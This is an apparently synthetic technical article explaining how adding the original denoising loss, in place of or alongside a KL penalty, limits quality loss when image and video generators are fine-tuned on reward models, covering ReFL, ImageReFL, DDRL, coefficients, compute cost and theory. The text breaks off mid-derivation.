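# Adding the original denoising loss to reward fine-tuning of image generators

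## Background: denoising, reward fine-tuning and the loss of image quality

Reward fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained image or video generator to raise the score that a reward model gives its output. The reward model is a network or rule that scores an image for a prompt, in place of human judgement. Developers use reward fine-tuning because a generator trained only to imitate pictures from the internet often ignores parts of a prompt or draws malformed bodies. The tuning reduces these faults at first, but if it continues too long, the score tends to keep rising while the pictures become more alike, lose realism or fill up with oddities that happen to score well.

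Two methods are commonly used to limit the loss of image quality. One is a KL penalty, which grows as the generator moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before the tuning. The other is to keep training the generator on its original task, denoising real captioned images, alongside the reward updates. Researchers disagree about which works better.

### How a generator learns to denoise

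A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of the noise at a time. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave a simple training recipe for it. Take a real image $x_0$, pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (they used $T = 1000$), draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

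The numbers $\bar\alpha_t$ follow a fixed schedule that falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so $x_1$ is a nearly clean picture and $x_T$ is nearly pure noise. The network receives $x_t$, the step $t$ and, in a text-to-image model, the caption $c$. It returns a guess at the noise, and the loss is the squared error of the guess:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2\,\right]$$

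A gradient step lowers this error a little, and the procedure repeats with another image. Stable Diffusion and similar models add the noise to a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels, but the loss keeps the same form. Each training example takes little compute because the formula for $x_t$ gives the result at any noise level directly. Only generating a new image requires the whole chain of steps.

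Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a bound on the likelihood of the training data, in which the error at each step has its own weight. They dropped the weights because the pictures came out better: on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, FID (a distance from real images, explained below, where lower is better) was 3.17 without the weights and 13.51 with them. The simplified loss puts less emphasis than the bound does on the steps with very little noise. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) found that these late steps of sampling fill in the fine detail, while the early steps settle what broad kind of image will appear.

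Many recent generators use flow matching instead. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) describes the goal as learning a velocity field, a function that gives, for every point and time, the direction in which to move so that samples of noise end up as samples of data. In the version that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adopt, a straight line joins each real image $x_0$ to a noise sample $x_1$, with time $t$ running from 0 to 1:

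$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v = x_1 - x_0, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,x_1}\left[\,\|v - v_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\,\right]$$

The model now predicts the velocity $v$, but the task is nearly the same, because $x_t$ and $v$ together determine both the clean image, $x_t - t\,v$, and the noise, $x_t + (1-t)\,v$. The term "denoising loss" covers both noise prediction and velocity prediction.

### Reward models and where their scores hold

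Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built an early general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation, and their procedure is typical. They took prompts that real users had written, each with four to nine generated images, and hired annotators to rank the images. Valid rankings for 8,878 prompts gave 136,892 compared pairs. The network $f$ takes a prompt $p$ and an image and returns one number, and for each pair in which people preferred $x_i$ to $x_j$ the training lowers

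$$-\log \sigma\big(f(p, x_i) - f(p, x_j)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the absolute level of a score means little. HPSv2 and PickScore, two other widely used reward models, come from fine-tuning CLIP, a network that matches pictures with texts, on human comparisons. Some rewards need no human votes at all: a program can count the objects that a detector finds and compare the count with the prompt.

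Annotators in the ImageReward project agreed with one another on about 65% of pairs. The finished model picked the preferred image in 65.1% of test comparisons, so it predicts a person's choice about as well as another person does. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Training does not constrain the model's scores for pictures unlike any that the annotators compared, and reward fine-tuning can lead to such pictures because it searches for high scores. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes how the generator drifts into regions outside the reward model's training data, where poor samples get high scores.

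Reward models can also miss visible structural faults. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of generated images, each with one clean image and one with a visible structural fault. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. A popular aesthetic predictor did so in only 84, and ImageReward in 133, with seven ties. The set is small and the researchers selected it themselves, but a reward that can't distinguish clean images from faulty ones doesn't train the generator to avoid the faults.

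### Two ways of raising the reward

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the main methods, which fall into two families. Methods in the first family, which includes ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, score a generated image with a reward model and backpropagate the gradient of the score through that model to the generator's weights. This requires a differentiable reward. Backpropagating through every denoising step also takes a lot of memory, so ReFL and some versions of DRaFT backpropagate through only one late step.

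DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO use policy gradients. They treat each denoising step as an action in a decision process, score the finished rollout (an image or video that the current model generates during training), and make the steps behind high-scoring rollouts more probable. Only the number matters, so any reward will do. Flow-GRPO generates a group of $G$ images for the same prompt and gives image $i$ the group-relative advantage

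$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Images that beat their group's average become more likely and the rest become less likely.

### What goes wrong

Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, show the decline in a plain ReFL run. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise HPSv2.1, an updated version of the human preference score. The run used only the captions of an image collection and none of its photographs, so it had no real images to denoise. The original model's pictures are varied and not especially attractive. As training goes on, they become more appealing but also more alike, with similar faces and similar spots of light in the backgrounds. The HPSv2.1 score rises through the run, while the variety among images for the same prompt falls and FID gets worse.

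This is usually called reward hacking, where the reward score rises but people judge the images to be no better, or even worse. The ReFL run only partly fits this definition, because its images did become more appealing for a while. Two separate faults can be distinguished, and the first is in the reward. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds images token by token instead of by denoising, on several rewards in turn. HPS led to garish, over-saturated colour. Rewards based on object detection or prompt matching led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward they tried, including a combination of two, left duplicated limbs, bent rackets and merged bodies in the images.

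The other fault is that the generated images become too similar, and a better reward model would not necessarily fix this. Jena and colleagues argue this against the developers of DRaFT, who had blamed reward hacking on deficiencies in the rewards. Because an average can't exceed its largest value, a generator gets the highest expected reward for a prompt by producing the single top-scoring image every time, however well the reward model judges individual images. Their proof assumes a generator that can represent any distribution of images and a reward with one best image per prompt. Real training stops long before that limit, so the proof indicates the direction of the drift but little about its speed. *PRDP* (2024) reports a case where the drift went far. A model tuned on 45 animal names as prompts, using DDPO without a KL penalty and an aesthetic reward that depends only on the image,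 ended up making similar images for all of them.

### The two remedies

The KL penalty subtracts from the reward a measure of how far the tuned model $p_\theta$ has moved from the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\big)$$

The KL divergence here is the reverse KL, which is the average, over images the tuned model produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gives an image and the probability the reference model gives it. Diffusion models offer no direct way to compute this for whole images, so implementations add up the divergences of the individual denoising steps, which gives an upper bound. For Gaussian steps, each of these reduces to a squared difference between the two models' predictions. Jena and colleagues use $\|\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2$,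 and Flow-GRPO uses $\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ times a factor that depends on $t$. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) presents the pretrained model as the natural reference because the aim is to stay similar to it. According to *iADD* (2026), a model near its starting point has less room to exploit weaknesses in the reward. Staying close can also keep the model from higher rewards that are genuine, so several groups have tried to loosen the penalty where it seems unnecessary. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* scales the penalty for each sample according to its reward. *GARDO* (2025) applies it only to the roughly 10% of samples whose reward is most uncertain, as estimated with auxiliary reward models.

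The second remedy adds the denoising loss itself. Training then follows a mixed objective, the reward term and the denoising loss together, with a coefficient $\lambda$ to balance them:

$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x,c)\right] + \lambda\,L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta;\,\text{anchor data})$$

The anchor data are the images and captions on which the denoising loss is computed. Xu and colleagues included such a term in ReFL in 2023 to guard against rapid overfitting. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025) makes it central to the method and allows the anchor data to be real or synthetic. The added loss measures how well the tuned model still denoises images from a fixed collection, which may be better than anything the reference model could produce. The KL penalty is instead computed on images that the tuned model currently generates.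 Minimizing the added loss minimizes the forward KL, the divergence computed on samples from the data (or from the reference model, if it generated the anchor images), up to the weighting of noise levels that Ho and colleagues changed.

### How researchers measure the damage

Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two sets of images, usually generated ones and real ones. A recognition network turns each picture into a vector of features, and the distance follows from the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each set:

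$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lost realism and lost variety both raise FID, so a higher score alone does not show which has occurred. Because FID pools images from all prompts, it can fail to rise when a model produces the same composition every time for a given prompt. Any change of style also worsens the tuned model's FID, even a change that people wanted. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by human votes and found a rank correlation of only 0.09 with FID, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FID, since people judged images for real users' prompts while FID was computed using captions from COCO, a standard photograph collection. ImageReward's correlation with the votes fell from 1.00 to 0.77 when it was also computed using COCO captions.

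DINO-based diversity measures how much images generated from the same prompt vary. Sorokin and colleagues generate five images per prompt, pass them through DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and average the cosine distances between the resulting vectors. A higher value means more variation of any kind, useful or not, so a generator that fails in a different way each time can score well. CLIPScore measures how closely CLIP's vector for the image matches its vector for the caption. It tests whether the image matches the prompt, but it predicts people's preferences poorly. In Xu and colleagues' test, it picked the preferred image in 54.8% of comparisons.

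Researchers use preference scores such as HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward both as training rewards and to evaluate the resulting models. When a study reports the score it trained on, an increase shows little more than that the optimizer worked. A score not used in training is better evidence that the images improved, though HPSv2 and PickScore are both based on CLIP and may share its weaknesses.

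Blind human votes avoid that circularity. In Sorokin and colleagues' study, 20 people cast 4,800 votes on pairs of image rows for the same caption, with the rows in random order. They judged which row was more diverse, which was closer to the text and which was more appealing, or declared no preference. Votes are expensive, and the 65% agreement among ImageReward's annotators suggests they are also noisy, so a small difference in win rate can easily be chance.

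None of these measures isolates fine detail such as skin texture or wood grain. Xu and colleagues computed FID on images of 256 by 256 pixels, which have already lost much of this detail. DINO and CLIP compress a whole picture into one vector, and voters can find one row more appealing without looking at texture. An alternative is DeQA, a network that rates image quality, but it scored the clean image higher in only 104 of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs, even though the faults in those pairs were much coarser than lost texture.

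## How the denoising loss is combined with a reward update

An early version of the mixed objective comes from Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, who borrowed it from InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback the year before. They generated about 27,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from simple prompts such as "two green dogs in a city". Annotators marked each image as matching its prompt or not, and a reward model $r$ learned to predict the mark as a number between 0 and 1. The generator then trained to minimize

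$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{model}}}\big[-r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x|c)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x|c)\big]$$

$D_{\text{model}}$ holds the generated images, and $D_{\text{pre}}$ holds captioned images from the collection on which Stable Diffusion was pretrained. A diffusion model doesn't give $\log p_\theta$ directly, and the usual substitute is the denoising loss. So both terms are in effect denoising losses, one on generated images weighted by their rewards and the other on anchor data with a constant weight $\beta$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty, for which papers use the same letter.)

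Lee and colleagues added the original denoising loss because the generated images had little variety and the model overfitted to them. Each update used 256 generated images and 256 anchor images, and training ran for 10,000 updates. InstructGPT had used larger batches of pretraining data than of reward data. Lee and colleagues tried this too but saw little difference, which they attributed to the small size of their anchor set, 625,000 images. They did not compare the denoising loss with a KL penalty. They expected reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to give better models, but left it for later because it needs more tuning and engineering.

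This objective uses the reward only to weight existing images. Xu and colleagues criticized this design because, with weights between 0 and 1, the model still learns to imitate poor images, only less strongly than good ones. Their own method, ReFL, which followed two months later, keeps the anchor term and replaces the weighted imitation with a gradient from the reward model.

### ReFL, step by step

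One pass through ReFL's training loop updates the weights twice:

1. Take a captioned image from the anchor data, add noise at a random level, compute the denoising loss and update the weights.
2. Take a prompt from a separate list and draw a step $t$ at random between 1 and 10. Sampling has 40 steps and counts down, so these are the last ten.
3. Start from pure noise and run the denoising steps from 40 down to $t+1$ without storing anything for gradients.
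4. Run step $t$ with gradients switched on.
5. Predict the finished image from the result in a single jump, and decode it to pixels.
6. Score the image, convert the score to a loss, multiply by $\lambda = 0.001$, backpropagate to the weights through step $t$ only, and update them again.

Xu and colleagues chose the range in the second step after predicting the finished image at every point of the 40-step process and scoring each prediction with ImageReward. During the first 15 steps, all the scores were low. Between steps 15 and 30, good images began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. A reward gradient taken earlier would therefore carry little information. The step is chosen at random within the range because always using the very last step made training unstable and gave bad results.

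Xu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a learning rate of 0.00001. Each batch had 64 anchor examples and 64 reward examples. The anchor data were 625,000 image-caption pairs, selected by aesthetic score from LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from real users.

One detail of the published loss needs interpretation. The conversion from score to loss is given as ReLU, a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Minimizing the ReLU of the score itself would push good scores down, so a working version must include a change of sign or a margin. Two later methods from ByteDance, described by Ren, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-SD*, and by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *UniFL*, spell out such a form:

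$$L_{\text{reward}} = \max\big(0,\; \alpha - r(x,c)\big)$$

An image that scores above the threshold $\alpha$ then produces no reward gradient, which limits over-optimization independently of the denoising loss.

### DDRL: one update for both terms

DDRL, the method that *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* introduced in December 2025, combines the denoising loss with a policy gradient. For each prompt $c$, the algorithm takes one anchor image or video $\tilde x_0$ with that caption and generates $N$ rollouts from the current model. It scores the rollouts and gives each a weight $A^n$, the group-relative advantage of Flow-GRPO divided by a coefficient $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. Then, for each selected denoising step $t$ and each rollout $n$, the algorithm adds fresh noise $\epsilon^n$ to the anchor example, which gives $\tilde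 x_t^n$, and computes

$$L_t^n = \|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t^n, t, c) - \epsilon^n\|^2 \;-\; A^n \log p_\theta(x_t^n \,|\, x_{t+1}^n, c)$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary denoising loss, and the right-hand term is the policy-gradient term. In the video experiments, $N$ was 8 and sampling took 20 steps, and training used every second step. Each prompt therefore contributed 80 such losses, and the algorithm summed their gradients before updating the weights once.

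The reference model does not appear in the formula. It is needed only if the developers use it to generate anchor data, which they can do before training begins. The loss is also simpler than the objective from which the paper derives it, because it omits the separate weights for the noise levels and an exponential transformation of the reward.

DDRL removes the prompt from 20% of the denoising examples. This is standard in diffusion training because of classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique in which the network predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and the difference is exaggerated. DDRL's training rollouts don't use guidance, so the reward term never trains the prediction without a prompt. But the evaluation videos did use it, at a strength of 7 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. If training changed only the prediction with a prompt, the difference between the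 two predictions could include more than the prompt's effect, and guidance would exaggerate that too. The examples without prompts help keep the prediction without a prompt accurate.

### Alternating or summed updates

ReFL takes a step on each loss in turn, while DDRL takes a single step on their sum. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate, the choice would hardly matter, because two small successive steps end up almost where one combined step would.

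Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescales each gradient. For every weight in the network, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and it moves the weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, often $10^{-8}$. Multiplying a loss by 0.001 makes $m$ a thousand times smaller, but it does the same to $\sqrt{v}$, and the step stays the same. In a run that optimizes the reward alone, a coefficient of 0.001 on the reward therefore does almost nothing.

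When two losses alternate, the effect of the coefficient depends on whether they share the optimizer's running averages, $m$ and $v$. Suppose both gradients are about the same size before weighting and the reward has a coefficient of 0.001. If each loss has its own optimizer, each gradient is rescaled by its own history, and the reward moves the weights as far as the denoising loss does. If the losses share one optimizer, the denoising gradients dominate $v$, and the reward has roughly a thousandth of the influence. Sharing an optimizer works much like summing the losses, because $m$ blends the two gradients over successive steps. ReFL's published algorithm does not specify the optimizer, so its reward term, with a coefficient of 0.001, could be either very weak or of ordinary strength.

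Sorokin and colleagues train ImageReFL with AdamW and multiply the reward by 0.001 and the denoising loss by 0.00001. Coefficients this small can bring the gradients of individual weights close to $10^{-8}$, where AdamW's constant $\varepsilon$ is no longer negligible and shrinks the steps.

ImageReFL also alternates, but three out of four training steps start from a real photograph with noise added. The model denoises it, the reward model scores the result, and the denoising loss applies to the same photograph. The fourth step is a plain ReFL step, a full rollout from pure noise. Sorokin and colleagues introduced both the denoising loss and the full rollouts because training only on the reward from noised photographs overfitted severely.

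### Which noise levels the anchor covers

A denoising loss computed at one noise level directly constrains the model only at that level. The network uses the same weights at all levels, so the loss also has some effect at the others, but the choice of levels still affects which behaviour it helps preserve.

ReFL draws the noise level for its anchor images from the whole range, while its reward gradient passes only through the last ten of 40 steps. If the sampling steps are evenly spaced, only about a quarter of the anchor examples fall in the range where the reward acts directly. Jena and colleagues found that fine detail also forms in that range, so a developer worried about texture might draw more anchor examples at low noise. The other anchor examples are still useful. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that a ReFL-tuned model also changes its early steps to please the reward model, even though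 no gradient passes through them, because every step uses the same tuned weights.

ImageReFL computes the denoising loss at the noise level where its rollout starts. This suits the method because the fine-tuned model handles the final steps of image generation, while the original model handles the early ones. DDRL applies the denoising loss and the reward term at the same selected steps. In its image experiments, the noise levels of the anchor examples match the sampling steps exactly, so every level that receives a reward gradient also receives a denoising gradient.

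*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* also tested a schedule that uses less compute, with one denoising loss per rollout at a random noise level instead of one at every selected step. After 256 iterations, the reward for text-to-video generation was 0.636 with the reduced schedule and 0.627 with the full one. The paper concludes that the two are equally effective. But for image-to-video generation, the reward was 0.143 with the reduced schedule and 0.180 with the full one, a noticeable gap given that the untuned model scores 0.079. These rewards were also used in training, so they don't show whether the reduced schedule protects quality equally well.

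### Real, curated and self-generated anchor data

The denoising loss trains the model to produce images like the anchor images. Lee et al. and Xu et al. both used web images that an aesthetic predictor had rated highly, and training on these could make a model's pictures more attractive even without a reward term. A KL penalty doesn't have this effect because it only keeps the model close to the original. When a mixed objective with selected anchor data does better than a KL penalty, part of the gain may therefore come from the data.

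DDRL's video experiments reduce this problem by taking anchor videos from the high-quality dataset on which the developers had already fine-tuned the base model, so the data contain little that the model hasn't been trained to imitate. The runs used at most 8,000 distinct examples, a small fraction of that dataset. ImageReFL uses COCO photographs of ordinary scenes with plain descriptions. These should discourage the glossy look that preference scores encourage, though they could also limit improvements in style that people want.

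The methods also differ in how the anchor images relate to the reward prompts. ReFL draws them from separate collections, so a model could keep denoising web images well while its output for users' prompts deteriorates. DDRL uses an anchor example with the same caption as the rollouts. ImageReFL uses the same photograph for both the denoising and reward terms.

Many developers who tune an openly released generator don't have its training data, but they can use the original model to generate the anchor images. DreamBooth set the precedent in 2022. It teaches a generator one subject, such as somebody's dog, from a handful of photographs. Training on so few pictures tends to make the model forget what other dogs look like, so DreamBooth also uses the original model to generate images of the general class, with a prompt such as "a dog", and adds the denoising loss on those images to the loss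 on the photographs. DreamBooth calls this added term the prior-preservation loss. DreamBooth has no reward model, but the term works the same way as in a mixed objective.

In DDRL's image experiments, the reward measured how accurately a model renders text, and the anchor data were images that the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, had generated in advance. Many of these images contain misspelled text. The developers accepted this because the images still have rich backgrounds, which a text reward does not preserve. But errors in the anchor data work against the reward, and the same would happen with any other fault of the base model, such as malformed hands.

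Using self-generated data makes the comparison with a KL penalty fairer, because both methods then use information only from the original model. They still differ slightly because the base model generated the anchor images with classifier-free guidance at a strength of 4.5. The denoising loss therefore trains the network to produce without guidance what it used to produce with guidance, whereas a KL penalty computed on unguided predictions would keep the model close to its weaker, unguided behaviour.

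### Why the published coefficients cannot be compared

Published coefficients for the denoising loss differ greatly. The row for the reward-weighted loss lists the values that Xu and colleagues chose when they re-implemented Lee and colleagues' method for comparison.

| Method | What the reward term contains | Reward weight | Denoising weight | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-weighted loss | denoising error times a reward from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
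| ReFL | score with mean near 0 and variance near 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| ImageReFL | score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 |
| DDRL, video | standardized score times a log-probability | 100 (from β = 0.01) | 1 | 100 |
| DDRL, images | standardized score times a log-probability | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

ReFL and ImageReFL are closely related, but their ratios differ by a factor of 100,000. That does not mean ImageReFL relies 100,000 times less on its anchor data.

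The rewards have different scales. ReFL uses ImageReward's score, which typically varies by about one unit between images. Sorokin and colleagues map every reward model's score to the range from 0 to 1, so the same improvement in an image may change the reward much less.

The squared error in the denoising loss can also be a sum or an average. Papers write $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2$, which strictly means the sum over all the numbers in the noise, but much training code takes the mean. At its usual resolution, Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a compressed image of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. If one group summed and another averaged, the same published coefficient would give the denoising loss 16,384 times more weight in the first group's training. This could explain most of the gap between the two methods, but neither paper's formulas show which version its code uses.

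The optimizer may cancel ReFL's coefficient entirely. The learning rates also differ (0.0003 for ImageReFL and 0.00001 for ReFL), which changes how far the model moves in a given number of steps.

DDRL's figures are on yet another scale. The method standardizes advantages within each group, so multiplying the reward by ten has no effect. But it multiplies those advantages by the log-probability of a denoising step. For a Gaussian step, this is a squared error divided by $2\sigma_t^2$, where $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise the sampler adds at that step. A sampler that adds less noise therefore produces larger reward gradients with the same coefficient.

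Only the ratio for the reward-weighted loss can be interpreted directly, because both of its terms are denoising errors. A $\beta$ of 0.5 gives an anchor image the same weight as a generated image with a reward of 0.5. For the other methods, it would be useful to know the relative size of the two gradients during training, after all the scaling. Anyone adopting one of these methods has to measure that or search for a coefficient from scratch.

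### Later methods that left the term out

Some methods that build on ReFL omit the denoising loss from their own feedback objectives. One is *Hyper-SD* (Ren et al.), which speeds up Stable Diffusion so that it needs only one to eight steps, and another is *UniFL* (Zhang et al.). Both papers present ReFL's loss as the reward term alone.

Both methods still use real images. They add noise to a COCO photograph, have the model denoise it, and run a segmentation network on the result to outline each object. The loss compares these outlines with the ones people drew for the original photograph. This trains the model to restore the objects' shapes but barely constrains the texture inside the outlines, whereas the denoising loss would penalize errors in that texture.

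Each group also limits the damage in other ways. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the model quickly overfits the reward when prompts are chosen at random, so they select a more varied set. When they train the model to work in fewer steps, they also keep updating one reward model to tell generated images from real ones. Ren and colleagues warn that learning from feedback can shift the look of the output in ways users may not want, so they store the change in a separate add-on that users can blend with the rest of the model at any strength.

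The name "ReFL" therefore now refers to two different procedures. Sorokin and colleagues showed the loss of variety in a plain ReFL run without anchor data, so their result is not evidence against the algorithm that Xu and colleagues published. The same caution applies to any comparison in which a new method beats "ReFL".

### Memory and computing cost

A KL penalty needs the reference model's predictions on images that the tuned model has just generated. These can't be computed in advance, so a frozen copy of the network is usually kept in memory. For the larger video model in the DDRL experiments, which has 14 billion parameters, this copy takes about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The denoising loss doesn't need it. DDRL also has no "old" model, a second copy that some policy-gradient methods keep for generating rollouts. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models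 at Scale* counts the absence of both copies as a large saving.

The saving from not storing a separate reference model mostly disappears with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Switching off the added matrices gives back the reference model, so there is no need for a second copy. DDRL's image experiments used LoRA.

Computing time is harder to compare. The paper counts network evaluations per prompt. With $N$ rollouts and $|T|$ selected steps, the full version of DDRL uses $2N|T|$ evaluations in its training phase, half for the reward term and half for the denoising loss. The reduced schedule uses $N(1+|T|)$. According to the paper, this is close to the count for DanceGRPO, a policy-gradient method without a KL penalty, and half the count for Flow-GRPO.

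These counts treat all evaluations alike, but they don't cost the same. The reference model only has to make a prediction, whereas each denoising loss also requires a backward pass to compute gradients. A backward pass usually costs about twice as much as a forward pass. With DDRL's video settings of 8 rollouts and 10 selected steps, that rule of thumb gives the following estimates:

| Regularization | Network evaluations | With a backward pass | Cost in forward passes |
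| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| KL penalty at every selected step | 160 | 80 | 320 |
| Denoising loss at every selected step | 160 | 160 | 480 |
| One denoising loss per rollout | 88 | 88 | 264 |

In every case, generating the eight rollouts adds 160 forward passes, and scoring them takes additional compute. Counting generation but not scoring, training takes about 20% more compute with the KL penalty than with no regularization, 60% more with the full denoising loss, and 6% more with the less frequent schedule. So the denoising loss takes less compute than a KL penalty only if it is computed less often. Developers could reduce the KL penalty's compute in the same way, by calculating it at one random step per rollout.

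In ReFL, the anchor adds little computation. Each scored image needs between 31 and 40 network evaluations, one of them with gradients, plus the decoder and the reward model, while each anchor image needs a single evaluation with gradients. Preparing the anchor data is likely to be the larger burden, because someone has to collect, caption and filter the images, or generate them with the original model, before training starts.

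## What the two objectives aim at in theory

The denoising loss and the KL penalty both reduce to a squared difference between two predictions. They differ in which prediction is the target and which noisy images are used to compare the predictions.

### Two squared gaps

Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image $x_t$, each with different noise, so no network can predict the noise exactly. The ideal prediction is the average noise over all these possibilities:

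$$\epsilon^*(x_t,t,c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon \mid x_t, c\right]$$

The average runs over the images in the anchor data. The network's error is then $(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon^*) + (\epsilon^* - \epsilon)$. For any given $x_t$ the second bracket averages to zero, so squaring the sum leaves no cross term:

$$L_{\text{denoise}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim \text{noised anchor data}}\|\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon^*\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon^* - \epsilon\|^2$$

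The last term is irreducible noise. It doesn't depend on the network's weights, so training can only reduce the first term. The KL penalty, without the weights for the individual steps, has the same form as that first term:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim \text{the model's own rollouts}}\|\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

The denoising loss therefore keeps the model close to a dataset, while the KL penalty keeps it close to another model, including that model's faults. Jena and colleagues describe a related problem, "reference mismatch", in which the images people prefer have features that the reference model's images lack. When the reference model generated the anchor data, $\epsilon^*$ is close to $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ (apart from the effect of guidance), and the two methods differ mainly in where they measure the gap between the model's prediction and its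 target.

The gradients also differ at the start of training. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's prediction with respect to its weights, the KL penalty's gradient at one noisy image is $2J^\top(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$. This is exactly zero at first, because the tuned model is still a copy of the reference model. The penalty has no influence until the reward has moved the weights. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, split the corresponding gradient for flow matching into two parts. In the notation for noise prediction it is

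$$2J^\top(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon^*) \;-\; 2J^\top(\epsilon - \epsilon^*)$$

The first part is the useful signal. It is zero on average only if pretraining has already minimized the loss on these anchor images, so with new anchor data the model starts to change even if the reward is constant. The second part is random noise that averages to zero over many examples but doesn't shrink as the model improves. When the model drifts only slightly from the data, the signal is therefore weak relative to the noise. The KL penalty corrects small deviations more precisely because it compares two predictions that the networks compute exactly, which avoids this noise.

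### The optimum of each objective

Suppose that the generator can represent any distribution $p$ over images and that training runs until the objective stops improving. Suppose also that the reference model has learned the data distribution $q$ perfectly, so both methods refer to the same distribution. The temperature $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the reward $r$.

With a KL penalty, the objective is $\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. *DreOPD* (2026) gives a short proof of its well-known optimum. Define

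$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first part is a constant and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $p = p^*$. Each image's probability is its original probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward. An image with $q(x) = 0$ keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

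For diffusion models, this result requires one further condition, because in practice the penalty covers the whole denoising path, not just the finished image. Beltran-Velez and colleagues point out that the two penalties lead to the same distribution of finished images if training uses a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds so much noise during sampling that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. With other schedules, the optimum can differ somewhat.

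The mixed objective replaces the KL penalty with the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. After division by $\beta$ and removal of a constant, the task is to maximize

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{r(x)}{\beta} + \sum_x q(x)\log p(x) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_x p(x) = 1$$

At the optimum, a little extra probability must be worth the same everywhere, or moving some of it from one image to another would improve the total. The derivative with respect to $p(x)$ is $r(x)/\beta + q(x)/p(x)$. Setting it equal to a constant $\mu$ gives

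$$p(x) = \frac{q(x)}{\mu - r(x)/\beta}$$

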